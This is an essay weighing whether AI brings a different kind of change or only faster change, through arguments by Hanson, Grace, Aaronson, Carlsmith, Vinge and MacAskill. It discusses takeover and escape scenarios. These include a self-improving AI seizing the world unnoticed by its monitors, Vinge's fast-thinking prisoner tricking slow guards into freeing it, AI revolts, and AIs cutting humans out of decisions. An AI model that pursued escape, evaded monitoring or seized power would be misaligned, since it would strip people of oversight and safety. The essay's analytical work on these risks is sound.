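# Does AI change the world in a different way, or only faster?

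## The question and its terms

People's values and ways of living have changed throughout history, mostly through culture and far more slowly through genes. Attitudes to gods, elders, marriage and work differ greatly today from those of ancient Egypt or Greece. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence worry that it will take this process somewhere terrible. In a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human values had already changed a great deal and would keep changing without AI. Are people afraid of the speed at which the changes will come, he asked, or do they think AI will make a qualitative difference in the kind of change? That wording comes from the game designer Frank Lantz, who condensed several of Hanson's recorded conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars* and warns that he edits and paraphrases throughout.

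Grace first doubted that human values had really changed that much. She suspected that instrumental values (things people want for the sake of something else) change while core values, such as caring about the experience of happiness, stay the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. If Grace is right about the core values, the past is a poor guide to AI, because nothing in the past threatened them.

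The answer to Hanson's question also affects what people should do. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told him that the rate of change was the key factor, Hanson replied that the complaint might then not be about AI in particular, and that the remedy would be to slow down change in general. Slowing down would do little to reassure someone who thinks AI differs in kind, because they would expect the same bad outcome later.

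### How values change

Genetic change works through variation in the DNA that parents pass to their children. Each round of inheritance takes a human generation, roughly 25 years. Natural selection and chance determine which variants spread, and even a useful variant usually takes many generations to become common. Embryo selection and gene editing would add deliberate choice to this process.

Cultural change acts on learned beliefs, practices and values, which people pass on by teaching and imitation. Passing them on can take a whole childhood or a single afternoon, and it happens between strangers as well as from parent to child. Cultures also undergo selection. In Lantz's account of Hanson's view, cultures differ, some persist and grow, and others copy the successful ones.

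AI could change a society's values through culture, as any technology might, by altering what people do all day and whom they listen to. But AI systems could also become members of the society, making decisions and holding resources, with values of their own. The systems themselves would then vary in their design, their training data and the behaviour their developers reward. Each new version inherits whatever its developers keep from the last one, along with the human writing they train it on. Each round of change lasts as long as it takes to build the next version, which now means months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Hanson that AIs will never have our genes. Hanson replied that they could certainly have our memes, meaning the ideas and habits that people copy from one another.

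People have argued for decades over whether this last mechanism matters in itself or only because it is quick. In a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), John Clark argued that AI evolution would be entirely Lamarckian. The biologist Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. DNA does not work that way, but culture roughly does, and an AI could copy everything it had learned straight into its successor. Clark used this difference in mechanism to explain why AI would change so fast, so his argument ended as a claim about speed. Hanson answered that the mechanism suggests faster change, all else equal, and that the dispute is over how fast and whether all else really is equal.

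*Value drift* is change in what a society's members care about that earlier members did not choose or endorse. Hanson told Mowshowitz that a visitor from antiquity would be dismayed that we no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages, that we talk back to authority, and that we put romance ahead of family devotion. Mowshowitz thought that most such visitors would, on reflection, come to accept much of modern life, including the end of slavery. The definition allows for both views, because drift can turn out well or badly.

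*Compression* means that the same sequence of changes takes place in less calendar time, and it can be uniform or uneven. Under *uniform acceleration*, every process speeds up by the same factor, including the human response, as in a film played at double speed, where a fire spreads twice as fast and the characters run from it twice as fast. Under *uneven acceleration*, some processes speed up more than others, as if the fire spread twice as fast but the characters still ran at their normal speed. The outcome then depends on the *response rate*, or how quickly people and institutions notice a change and correct for it.

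In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney described an uneven case in which new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear" in which some people push ahead, others hang back, and others try to hold things together. Hanson countered that economic growth has long been like this. There have always been more ideas than anyone could implement, he wrote, and the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited how fast it happens. If that limit holds, uneven acceleration corrects itself, but it may stop holding once those absorbing the change are no longer people. When Hanson told Mowshowitz that change won't outrun our ability to adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are.

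### Four senses of "a different kind"

A difference in kind is one that cannot be described as more or less of the same thing. Applied to AI, the phrase has at least four senses, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Sometimes "a different way" means a wider range of outcomes. Grace suggested to Hanson that an AI could have any values at all, whereas humans could not, perhaps because we are particular biological creatures. Her example of a bad outcome was a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Hanson replied that humans are highly plastic, which he called the main lesson of anthropology. They disagree about which end states each kind of mind can reach, regardless of how long that takes.

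Mowshowitz was referring to the mechanism when he said that building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) means running a very different kind of engine. But new rules of inheritance and selection may still produce the same outcome. A child who picks up French at home and an adult who learns it from a textbook use different mechanisms, and both end up speaking French. Anyone who relies on this sense still needs to argue that the new mechanism leads to an outcome the old one would not.

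The question is also about how much people can steer the change. Aaronson found an abrupt takeover more alarming than gradual change partly because people would have much less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. Mowshowitz worried about futures that biological humans no longer control. How much control humans could lose depends on how much they have now. Hanson thinks it is limited, because the world has been competitive and decentralised, with nobody running it.

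Finally, speed can alter the outcome of a change if it exceeds a *critical rate*. Above this rate, a system fails to keep up, although it could have kept up with a slower change of the same size.

Later sections test each of the four, but Hanson's either-or already looks too simple. A wider range or a new mechanism would exist however slowly AI arrived. A critical rate is purely a matter of speed, yet crossing it changes where things end up, so a person could answer "both" to Hanson without contradiction. People may lose the ability to steer because events move too fast for them, or because they face something more capable than they are, which could take centuries. Hanson himself suspects that much talk of AI's difference expresses *partiality*, his word for favouring one's own side of some difference between agents.

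### How much faster change has already become

Hanson told Mowshowitz that the world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, that a few hundred years ago it doubled every 1,000 years, and that 20,000 years ago it doubled every 250,000. The figures go back to Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which models two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time.

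One model adds exponential curves, so that a fast-growing sector starts small inside the old economy and eventually outweighs it. It needs four curves. One of them, which has a doubling time of 58 years from about 1730, has no obvious interpretation and seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson prefers a model with three curves, which joins each neighbouring pair x and y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A large value of a gives a sudden switch to the faster curve, and a value near zero gives a very slow one. The fit gave 2.4 for the move to farming, which is fairly sharp, and 0.094 for the move to industry.

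| Step | Rounded figures | Four curves added | Three curves, adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 250,000 ÷ 1,000 = 250 times faster | 230,000 ÷ 860 = 267 | 224,000 ÷ 909 = 246 |
| Farming to industry | 1,000 ÷ 15 = 67 times faster | 860 ÷ 15 = 57 | 909 ÷ 6.3 = 144 |

The rounded figures match the paper, but Hanson's claim that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before is true of industry only with a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy had not reached that speed. In the preferred model, the industrial mode does not outweigh the old one until 2020, and Hanson explains the observed doubling time of 15 years as the pace in the middle of a long, slow transition. At observed speeds, industry grew about 60 times faster than the mode before it. The 15-year figure is also old, since it already appears in Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth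 Trends*. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of about 4.7 per cent a year; at 3 per cent it would take 23 years.

The forager figure is much less reliable, because nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age. Hanson used a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates, but substituted two newer population figures for the time before 10,000 B.C. These were about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 B.C. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years, and a different guess at either population would change the result. Hanson concedes in a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". Growth has undoubtedly sped up enormously, but the factor of 250 is a rough estimate.

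It is also unclear whether the curve shows separate modes at all. The Cold Takes blog post *a note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode, which is the question of degree or kind applied to output. Hanson fitted one smoothly accelerating curve, a hyperbola, to the same data. Its average error was 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for his own models, and it reached infinite output in 2004. But a hyperbola has fewer parameters to adjust, so it was always likely to fit worse.

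The doubling times measure how fast an economy grows, so any conclusion about how fast its members' values change needs a further step. Hanson himself asked Mowshowitz to separate increases in power from changes in attitude. He also remarked that the same rate of change disrupted society more a century ago, because people could see it as they moved from farms to cities and got used to cars.

### From a speed ratio to a new regime

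Thirty years before Hanson's conversation with Grace, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a much stronger conclusion from similar ratios. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can ask "what if?" and run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, and concluded that with them we enter "a regime as radically different from our human past" as humans are from the lower animals.

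Both premises of Vinge's argument are about speed, but its conclusion is about a difference in kind. The conclusion follows only if greater speed is what made humans so different from animals, and other things changed at that step too. People can discard a failed idea with almost no loss, whereas a failed experiment in natural selection ends a life. They can also aim at a goal before anything has rewarded them for reaching it, and tell one another what they found. In that passage, Vinge describes the step to machines as the same activity on faster equipment.

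Hanson's growth figures suggest that the size of a speed-up is a poor sign of whether something new in kind has arrived. As a reference point, he included the brains of the largest animals, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. The foragers' doubling time was 224,000 years, a speed-up of about 150 times. The change from foraging to farming brought a larger speed-up, of 246 times, even though foragers and farmers were the same species and differed less from each other than humans do from other animals. The comparison is loose because, as Hanson cautions, brain size is not obviously a form of economic output.

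Hanson had attacked the inference when he organised the 1998 debate around Vinge's essay. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge expected the same transformation over a few years, so Hanson saw the essential difference as "one of timing". He took the underlying claim to be that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two objections. First, progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers became vastly faster over the following century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that the world's computing power might still be too small to matter. This is a fair answer to the objection about computers, but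 it doesn't address the one about brains.

Vinge had conceded part of this in the essay. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. He thought the best way to guess at the future was to consider minds that are better as well as faster. In Finney and colleagues' discussion he restated his claim without a ratio, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

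Vinge did think speed alone could defeat one human plan, keeping such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, they could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Three years of thinking for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the guards. The guards would lose control of what happened next even if the prisoner were no wiser than they are.

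## The view that AI only brings ordinary change sooner

Hanson's own answer is that AI mostly brings forward changes that were coming anyway. He set it out in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had just shown many people what machines in human roles might be like, and he started from three premises:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic.
2. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy.
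3. Past trends and the best available theories both suggest that technology and the economy will change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

Hanson concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. AI researchers call a system *aligned* if its goals match what people want from it. By that standard, he wrote, our descendants will be unaligned even if nobody builds AI. If this happens soon enough, we will still be alive and in conflict with people more powerful than ourselves.

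### How much change fits into a decade

At 50 times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as 500 years at today's pace. Five hundred years ago, Europe was in the early Reformation. Hanson also described a world that goes through a thousand years of cultural change in a decade, which is 100 times the present rate. If the economy sped up to match, its doubling time would fall from 15 years to under four months at 50 times the present rate and about eight weeks at 100 times. Hanson told Mowshowitz that we would still be adapting if the economy doubled every year, but that would be only a 15-fold speed-up.

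Many people now alive might see little of this. If the rate of change rises by 4 per cent a year, it will be about 50 times higher after a century. That century would hold about 1,250 years of change at the starting rate, but only about 155 of them would fall in its first half. An abrupt switch to faster growth could come much sooner. Hanson gave no date for the speed-up, so we don't know whether we would overlap with these unaligned descendants at all.

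A lot of change also need not take a society far from where it started. In Lantz's account, Hanson says that foragers acquired "farmer values" when they took up farming, and that people have partly returned to forager values as they have grown richer over the past few centuries. On this view, they still live like farmers at work, with hierarchies and obedience, but like foragers at home, with democracy, travel, art and promiscuity. If values wandered at random, the typical distance from the starting point would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so fifty times as much change would take a society only about seven times as far. Its older members might still hate the result, but nobody can use the size of the speed-up to work out how different the society would be.

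The third premise is the hardest to assess because Hanson meant it to hold even without AI, and something else would then have to make the economy grow 50 times faster. Aaronson told him that he found it hard to imagine technology advancing but never toward AI. Hanson's candidate is "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains, which he expects to inherit human plasticity and eventually become very strange. But in Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he describes a world of ems as having "a certain kind of AI". Without AI of any kind, the premise depends on extrapolating from a few growth modes, the oldest of which he estimated from very poor data. Someone could accept that humans are plastic and that culture follows the economy, and still expect a world without AI to drift at roughly today's pace.

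### Three differences from a sudden takeover

Hanson compared his fast human future with the scenario his Twitter followers said they feared most. In that scenario, nicknamed *foom*, a single AI suddenly finds a way to improve itself, conquers the world and, with greatly changed values, kills everyone. He granted three differences between the two futures but thought none justified treating AI as a separate problem.

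One difference between a foom, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and the ordinary human future is that a foom's descendants come from metal and mathematics rather than sex and parenting. Hanson questioned whether this could matter so much. He expects companies to press AIs to act as if they shared our values, because such products sell, just as adults press children to act that way until the children come to hold those values. He concedes that an AI not copied from a human brain could in principle have any values, but he thinks that in practice early AIs will fill roles close to those people once held, which will keep their values near ours.

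Foom is also much faster. Hanson puts its probability at much less than one per cent because it requires so many unlikely things. Someone would have to find a method of improvement that was far faster than any before it, worked on a very wide range of tasks and stayed secret within one project. The AI would have to turn from a tool into an agent with goals, those goals would have to change radically as it grew, and its owners would have to miss all of this while testing and monitoring a very profitable product. But these conditions may not be independent. One reader replied that a system able to improve itself would probably make sudden, broad progress. Suppose that sudden, broad and secret advances each have a one in ten chance. If they are independent, all three occur together once in a thousand cases. If a sudden advance is always broad too, the figure is one in a hundred, which is still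 small but ten times as high.

The last difference is that foom involves one AI, while ordinary change involves a whole world. Hanson conceded that a single AI would be less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. But he wrote that even with ordinary change, older minds' hopes of retiring quietly and living off their investments are far from assured if a thousand years of cultural change happen in a decade. Another reader thought he had left out the important difference, that all humans die in a foom.

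Hanson argued that anyone who fears AI but not future people must believe that human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed far faster than it does now. He asked how sure they were of that. He reported that most people who answered presumed human descendants would share far more of our values, but couldn't explain much about why.

A person who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that future humans will kill their elders and a 10 per cent chance that AIs will has good reason to worry more about AIs, even without being sure that either will happen. That person does need some reason for the gap, and Hanson's own precedents provide one. In the Info-Tech interview he says that new forms come to dominate, as foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and that everyone else is then at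 their mercy. A forager whose own children took up farming had much less to fear than one whose valley filled up with farmers from elsewhere. The other primates had few or no children among the newcomers. Hanson's challenge is a good one if AIs will treat us as children treat their parents, but people who expect AIs to arrive more like the farmers from elsewhere have an answer to it.

### Partiality

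If AIs are no more dangerous than fast-changing people, something else must explain why they frighten people more, and Hanson's explanation is partiality. According to Lantz, Hanson accepts that everyone needs some partiality, since neither genes nor cultures could evolve if their carriers promoted everything equally. He asks which kinds make evolutionary sense. He calls a group a "fertile faction" if promoting it also spreads your own genes or memes, as promoting your family or region does. Your generation is not one, because favouring it over later generations leaves nothing that can accumulate.

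Hanson illustrates this with people born on Earth and people born in space. If people on Earth banned emigration because settlers might grow rich and dominate the solar system, the ban would succeed but serve no purpose. All human genes are on Earth now, so the settlers would carry them too, and keeping everyone at home would only limit how far the lineage could spread. Hanson thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones is the same mistake, because human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, and refusing to let our descendants become other kinds keeps our lineage small. He expects creatures loyal to their lineage to outcompete creatures loyal to their present form.

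Comparing AIs to space settlers assumes much of what is in dispute. Settlers would have human genes and a human upbringing, while AIs would have only as much of our culture as they had absorbed. Mowshowitz worried even about the settlers, who might return more powerful after giving up music, art and everything else we care about. He defended partiality towards biological humans as a proxy for such things. Aaronson objected that we cannot learn from evolution which kinds of partiality we ought to have. He also distinguished wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to survive, and thought that far more people would accept the second.

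In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's diagnosis that fear of AI is partiality. As Carlsmith reconstructed the argument, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, seize power and steal, or to have values that would leave the future worthless. The argument then holds that neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be arbitrary favouritism. On this reconstruction, Hanson must show that AIs are not more dangerous before he can diagnose partiality, and he cannot use the diagnosis to show it. Carlsmith pointed out that some differences do warrant fear, giving the example of an imaginary Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. He added that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that it runs on silicon, and are happy to care about the welfare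 of digital minds. Prejudice against machines may explain some people's fear, but prejudiced people can still be right that AI is dangerous.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson doubts that anyone can make distant descendants, human or artificial, share our values, so he advises people to rely on law. An older version of this advice, in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares planning for a future of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and mostly need their neighbours to respect property. Hanson wrote that if the robots keep the peace with us through the same law they use among themselves, our retirement income should buy us a comfortable if not central place in their world.

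In 2023 he added an economic argument about a mild AI revolt, in which AIs free themselves but leave most other assets alone. Because AIs can multiply easily, competition would keep their wages near subsistence, so owning an AI would not be worth much. People who had put their savings into other assets could still do well. The argument applies only if the revolt is mild, and it doesn't show why AIs would keep it mild.

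The AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the law might come to cover both humans and AIs. The host, Daniel Filan, described a few decades in which AIs are smarter than people in some ways and dumber in others, so the two have to work together and AIs become part of the human property system. Later, AIs do essentially all the work, while humans live off land or companies they own. Assadi agreed with this description. It explains more than Hanson's retirement comparison does, because AIs join the system while they still need people. But it depends on that period lasting long enough for sharing the system to become a habit, and a 50-fold speed-up would shorten it.

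Aaronson thought Hanson had the order backwards. He said a Jewish family considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s might have found the laws acceptable, but would also have wanted to look at the culture, because law and culture change together. Hanson said large corporations serve the public because competition and law force them to, whatever their values. Aaronson answered that corporations consist of people whom others can blame. Hanson replied that the law makes office-holders answerable and could do the same to AIs in those positions, but Aaronson remained sceptical.

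Hanson's own forecast adds to Aaronson's worry, because cultural change also changes law. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that he expects law, trade, money and language to last indefinitely. They may, but a legal system can last a thousand years and still change whose property it protects. If a thousand years of change can happen in a decade, people who retire at the start of the decade cannot count on the same protection at the end.

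Carlsmith's main criticism concerned the same point. He wrote that Hanson takes it too much for granted that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs need not unite against us. The reader wrote that smart people could in principle defeat everyone else, but they never form a coalition because they have no common interest in doing it. Another reader replied that unless many of the AIs are reliably aligned, the result may look the same to us even without a coalition. That reply seems right, because rivalry among AIs protects humans only if some AIs gain by defending us, and rivals can also divide up the property of people too weak to keep it.

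### Accepting drift or steering it

Carlsmith also thought that Hanson moved too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. An employee can do a job well for reasons the employer would hate. Hanson's reply to Grace suggests that he sees the difficulty. He told her that humans don't know which of their own goals are fundamental, so it is hard to say whether an AI is doing things for the right reasons. That makes it unfair to hold AIs to a standard we cannot meet, but it also makes it harder to confirm Hanson's expectation that their values will be close to ours.

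Carlsmith found Hanson's claim about humans more interesting, and granted for the sake of argument that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless. Hanson had used this drift to make AI look less exceptional. Carlsmith replied that it wouldn't make a bad outcome from AI any more acceptable, and that anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to steer human change as well.

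Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that past people did not decide our values for us. Carlsmith called this a poor test, because almost anyone, even a being that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values instead. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not decided our values. They might be, if reasoning could have brought Aristotle to agree that slavery is wrong. But Hanson says that reason has had little to do with how values changed, and he seems to think the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection. If so, their example gives us no reason to welcome future changes in values.

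It is possible to steer future people's values without forcing anyone to think differently. Carlsmith imagined a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Diverting it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duty, does not brainwash Sally. Carlsmith admitted that controlling the values of future people still made him uncomfortable, and credited Hanson with noticing why it should.

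Hanson's practical case against steering is stronger. He told Mowshowitz that managing the evolution of values would require some form of global government, which people have little experience with and which carries enormous perils. He also told Grace that delaying change to gain more control was unlikely to matter in the long run. His great fear is that humanity will coordinate to prevent strange futures, never leave the solar system and slowly decay. Mowshowitz was willing to accept a global authority to avoid a disastrous AI. There are many options between these positions. Developers already choose what to reward in the next version of an AI, which is a form of steering that requires no world government, though competition may limit how far any one developer can take it.

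### Catastrophes

At the end of his account, Lantz suggested that people who fear AI could tell Hanson that they are worried about catastrophes, not drift. Values usually keep changing, but Lantz thought there might be a few "black holes" in the space of values, where a civilisation gets stuck for good. He compared them to rocks in front of a canoe, which travellers have a reason to avoid even if they don't know or much care where the river ends.

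Hanson's history shows that societies can survive large changes in their values, but a society that had fallen into a trap with no way out would not be here to report it. Hanson thinks the standard example of such a trap, an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, is a cartoonish extreme, because he cannot think of an evolutionary setting that would favour it. But as Lantz noted, the global ban on expansion that Hanson fears is the same sort of trap.

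If AI only speeds up change, we would face the same dangers as we would without it, only sooner. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore not, on its own, an objection to this view. Someone using Lantz's point against Hanson would also have to argue either that AI creates new dangers or that faster change makes dangers harder to avoid.

### Hanson's later view

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports that Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. He is still much less afraid of AI than most people who write about it. In *Beware Othering AIs* (2026), he again compares AIs to children, who may need discipline while they are immature but can eventually be free. He also recalls that US slaveholders justified slavery by wrongly claiming that freed slaves would kill them all. This example shows that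 people can badly misjudge those they have power over, but it is weaker evidence about AIs, because freed slaves were human beings with human needs and abilities. As one reader replied, neither children nor other adults can become unimaginably smarter than us.

Hanson's opinion of ordinary change has shifted much more. In 2023 he told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be well adapted to their circumstances. He no longer takes this for granted. In *Betrayed by Culture*, a post that appears in part in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift". In another interview, The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilisations robust. By autumn 2026 he was writing regularly about drift on his blog, publishing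 *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* in late September and *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* a few days later.

Hanson uses "drift" in these posts to mean cultural change that selection no longer corrects, so that a society can keep moving towards practices that weaken it. This is narrower than value drift in general. In *the end of culture* he says a remedy would require people to learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent systems of government, and come to value the long-run success of their groups. One of his ideas is to set up markets that estimate how well a small group will do in future, then reward its leaders when the estimate rises and fire them when it falls. He admits that it is hard to get most people to care about their groups' long-run success.

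In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is a bit more hopeful that AI could cure the drift, provided that broadly human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. Most people resist letting capitalism control more of human life, he argues, but they seem readier to let it control the lives of AIs. Competition among AIs could then select cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He warns that people might lose this chance if they love AIs so much that they protect them from capitalism, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture.

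Hanson's view has changed, though he has not become more fearful of AI. In 2023 he presented AI as a continuation of a familiar process that had on the whole served people well. He now thinks that process is failing among humans but might work again among AIs, because AI cultures would face a kind of selection that human cultures largely escape. He expects this difference in mechanism to change the outcome.

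Hanson's new hope also fits badly with his reassurance that AIs will resemble us. *Beware Othering AIs* argues that we can trust AIs in the end because we are giving them our culture, but *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* argues that they can help only if they are free to evolve away from it. A reader of the second post asked why we would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out of the loop. Hanson might answer that AIs are our descendants and that their success is ours. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he doesn't much mind whether the future shares his values, as long as it is large and full of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as most humans have found theirs. People who want humans to be among those beings would need another reason to expect that they will be.

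## The view that speed makes the difference

Scott Aaronson thought the rate of change was the key factor. According to Lantz, he told Hanson that people are fine with each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if those changes eventually add up to a very different future, but not with an abrupt takeover they can hardly influence, such as an alien invasion.

Aaronson's 1 per cent was only an illustration, but it shows how the same change could feel different at another speed. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of what the one before it valued, about 37 per cent of today's values will be left after 100 generations, or 2,500 years. Each generation sees only a small change. If change were 50 times faster, as in Hanson's forecast, people would live through 50 generations' worth of it in 25 years, and about 40 per cent of what they valued would be gone.

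Hanson replied that AI change will be continuous too, since each new version won't differ much from the old one. But if developers release a version every three months and each differs from the last by 1 per cent, 63 per cent of the original will have changed after 25 years. Aaronson's rule therefore protects people only if it limits change per human generation, however small the change between versions. Aaronson also told Hanson that he has little in common with himself at the age of two, but identifies with that child through the selves in between. A series of AI versions could be just as smooth, but existing people would not be part of it.

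One of Aaronson's examples of an abrupt takeover does not fit well with the claim that speed makes the difference. He mentioned the earlier human species that Homo sapiens interbred with a little but mostly wiped out. The Neanderthals took thousands of years to disappear, so many of them may have seen little change in their lifetimes, but the slow pace gave them no say in what replaced them. If people mainly want to keep their influence, speed matters to the extent that it takes influence away.

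### Losing control through speed

Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out that connection step by step in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. The argument runs:

1. Advances in AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
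2. Faster change leaves people less able to control events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

Grace and her co-authors compare this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. A driver who takes one second to react travels 14 metres at 50 km/h before braking, and 28 metres at 100 km/h. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, brakes that stop the car instantly would prevent a collision at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h.

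They use "control" to mean the ordinary ways people stay safe, such as noticing a problem while it is small, changing course, or preparing for trouble. They quote a 2021 passage by Joe Carlsmith about "warning shots", failures that reveal a danger before it becomes severe. If very little time separates the first warning shots from highly capable AI agents, researchers and governments have less time to act on them. The warnings may be as clear as they would have been if progress were slower, but they come too late to be of much use.

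The fourth premise does not concern speed. The argument also needs some reason to expect that AIs will want something different from what we want, or that events nobody steers will turn out badly, because the future might be fine if AIs made every decision but shared our aims. AI Impacts lists the objection that deliberate steering may have played little part in the survival of civilisations. Hanson would agree that nobody has been running the world. But people can correct a great deal without running the world, as when a town closes a contaminated well or a company recalls a faulty product. Very fast change would threaten those corrections too. It is harder to say how often a whole civilisation's survival has depended on such corrections, because before nuclear weapons a handful of people could rarely have ended one by choosing badly.

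The argument also covers four kinds of speed, and they are not equally peculiar to AI.

**AI systems may act faster than the people they replace.** Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards, is an extreme case. Ordinary software already trades shares faster than any person, but it follows rules that people chose for a narrow task. AI would bring that speed to decisions that now need human judgement.

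**Developers may produce new AI systems faster than people produced earlier technologies of similar importance.** That speed alone would make AI one more fast-moving industry. AI would differ from the others if its systems could replace the researchers who improve them.

**AI may invent other technologies, such as weapons, faster.** In this case the danger comes from the weapons, and having ten times as many human weapons scientists might have much the same effect.

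**Society may change faster in response to technology.** This claim is the least specific to AI, since people could have made it about electricity or the car.

AI Impacts itself raises the objection that the argument seems to support concern about many technologies and may not predict which of them deserve it. This objection is a serious problem for the claim about social change and a lesser one for the claim about inventions. It is much weaker against concern about AI that acts or improves itself faster than people can follow, because electricity did neither. AI Impacts adds that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. Losing control through speed could also cause many smaller disasters, and the argument makes a much stronger case for expecting those.

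### A century in a decade

To show what very fast change would be like, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse asked readers of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) to imagine everything that people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In this version, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, 30 newly independent states form within a year.

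The nuclear decisions are the most worrying part. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. After that the world has more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

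If AI packed a century of history into ten years, there would be ten times as many close calls per year, but the total risk of war would rise only if people handled each crisis worse. If that century contains ten close calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the total risk is just under 10 per cent, whether they are spread over a hundred years or ten. If haste doubles the chance of war to 2 per cent each time, the total risk is about 18 per cent.

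Robert Kennedy's account of the Cuban missile crisis supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about speed. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At ten times the speed, the entire crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. This is one participant's opinion about something that never happened, but it carries some weight because he had watched the discussion change over several days.

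The example works only if Kennedy's advisers still think at their normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if everything sped up equally, nothing else would change. But they expect technology to accelerate while people mostly don't, so they also imagine a century that lasts its full hundred years and brings just as much new technology, but in which everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the usual waking time to understand nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering, and to make just as many decisions.

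Institutions can be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible cause was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the pace, 150 days' worth of developments would happen in those 15 days.

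Their list of what the last century produced includes machines, but also political ideas such as feminism, decolonisation, fascism and state communism. These ideas might not spread ten times faster just because technology did. People often take up a moral cause after years of argument, or because they grew up among others who supported it. If moral ideas spread at their old pace, a society would have the weapons of 1945 with the politics of 1927. That might be worse than getting the weapons and politics of 1945 early together, though slower political change would also have delayed fascism.

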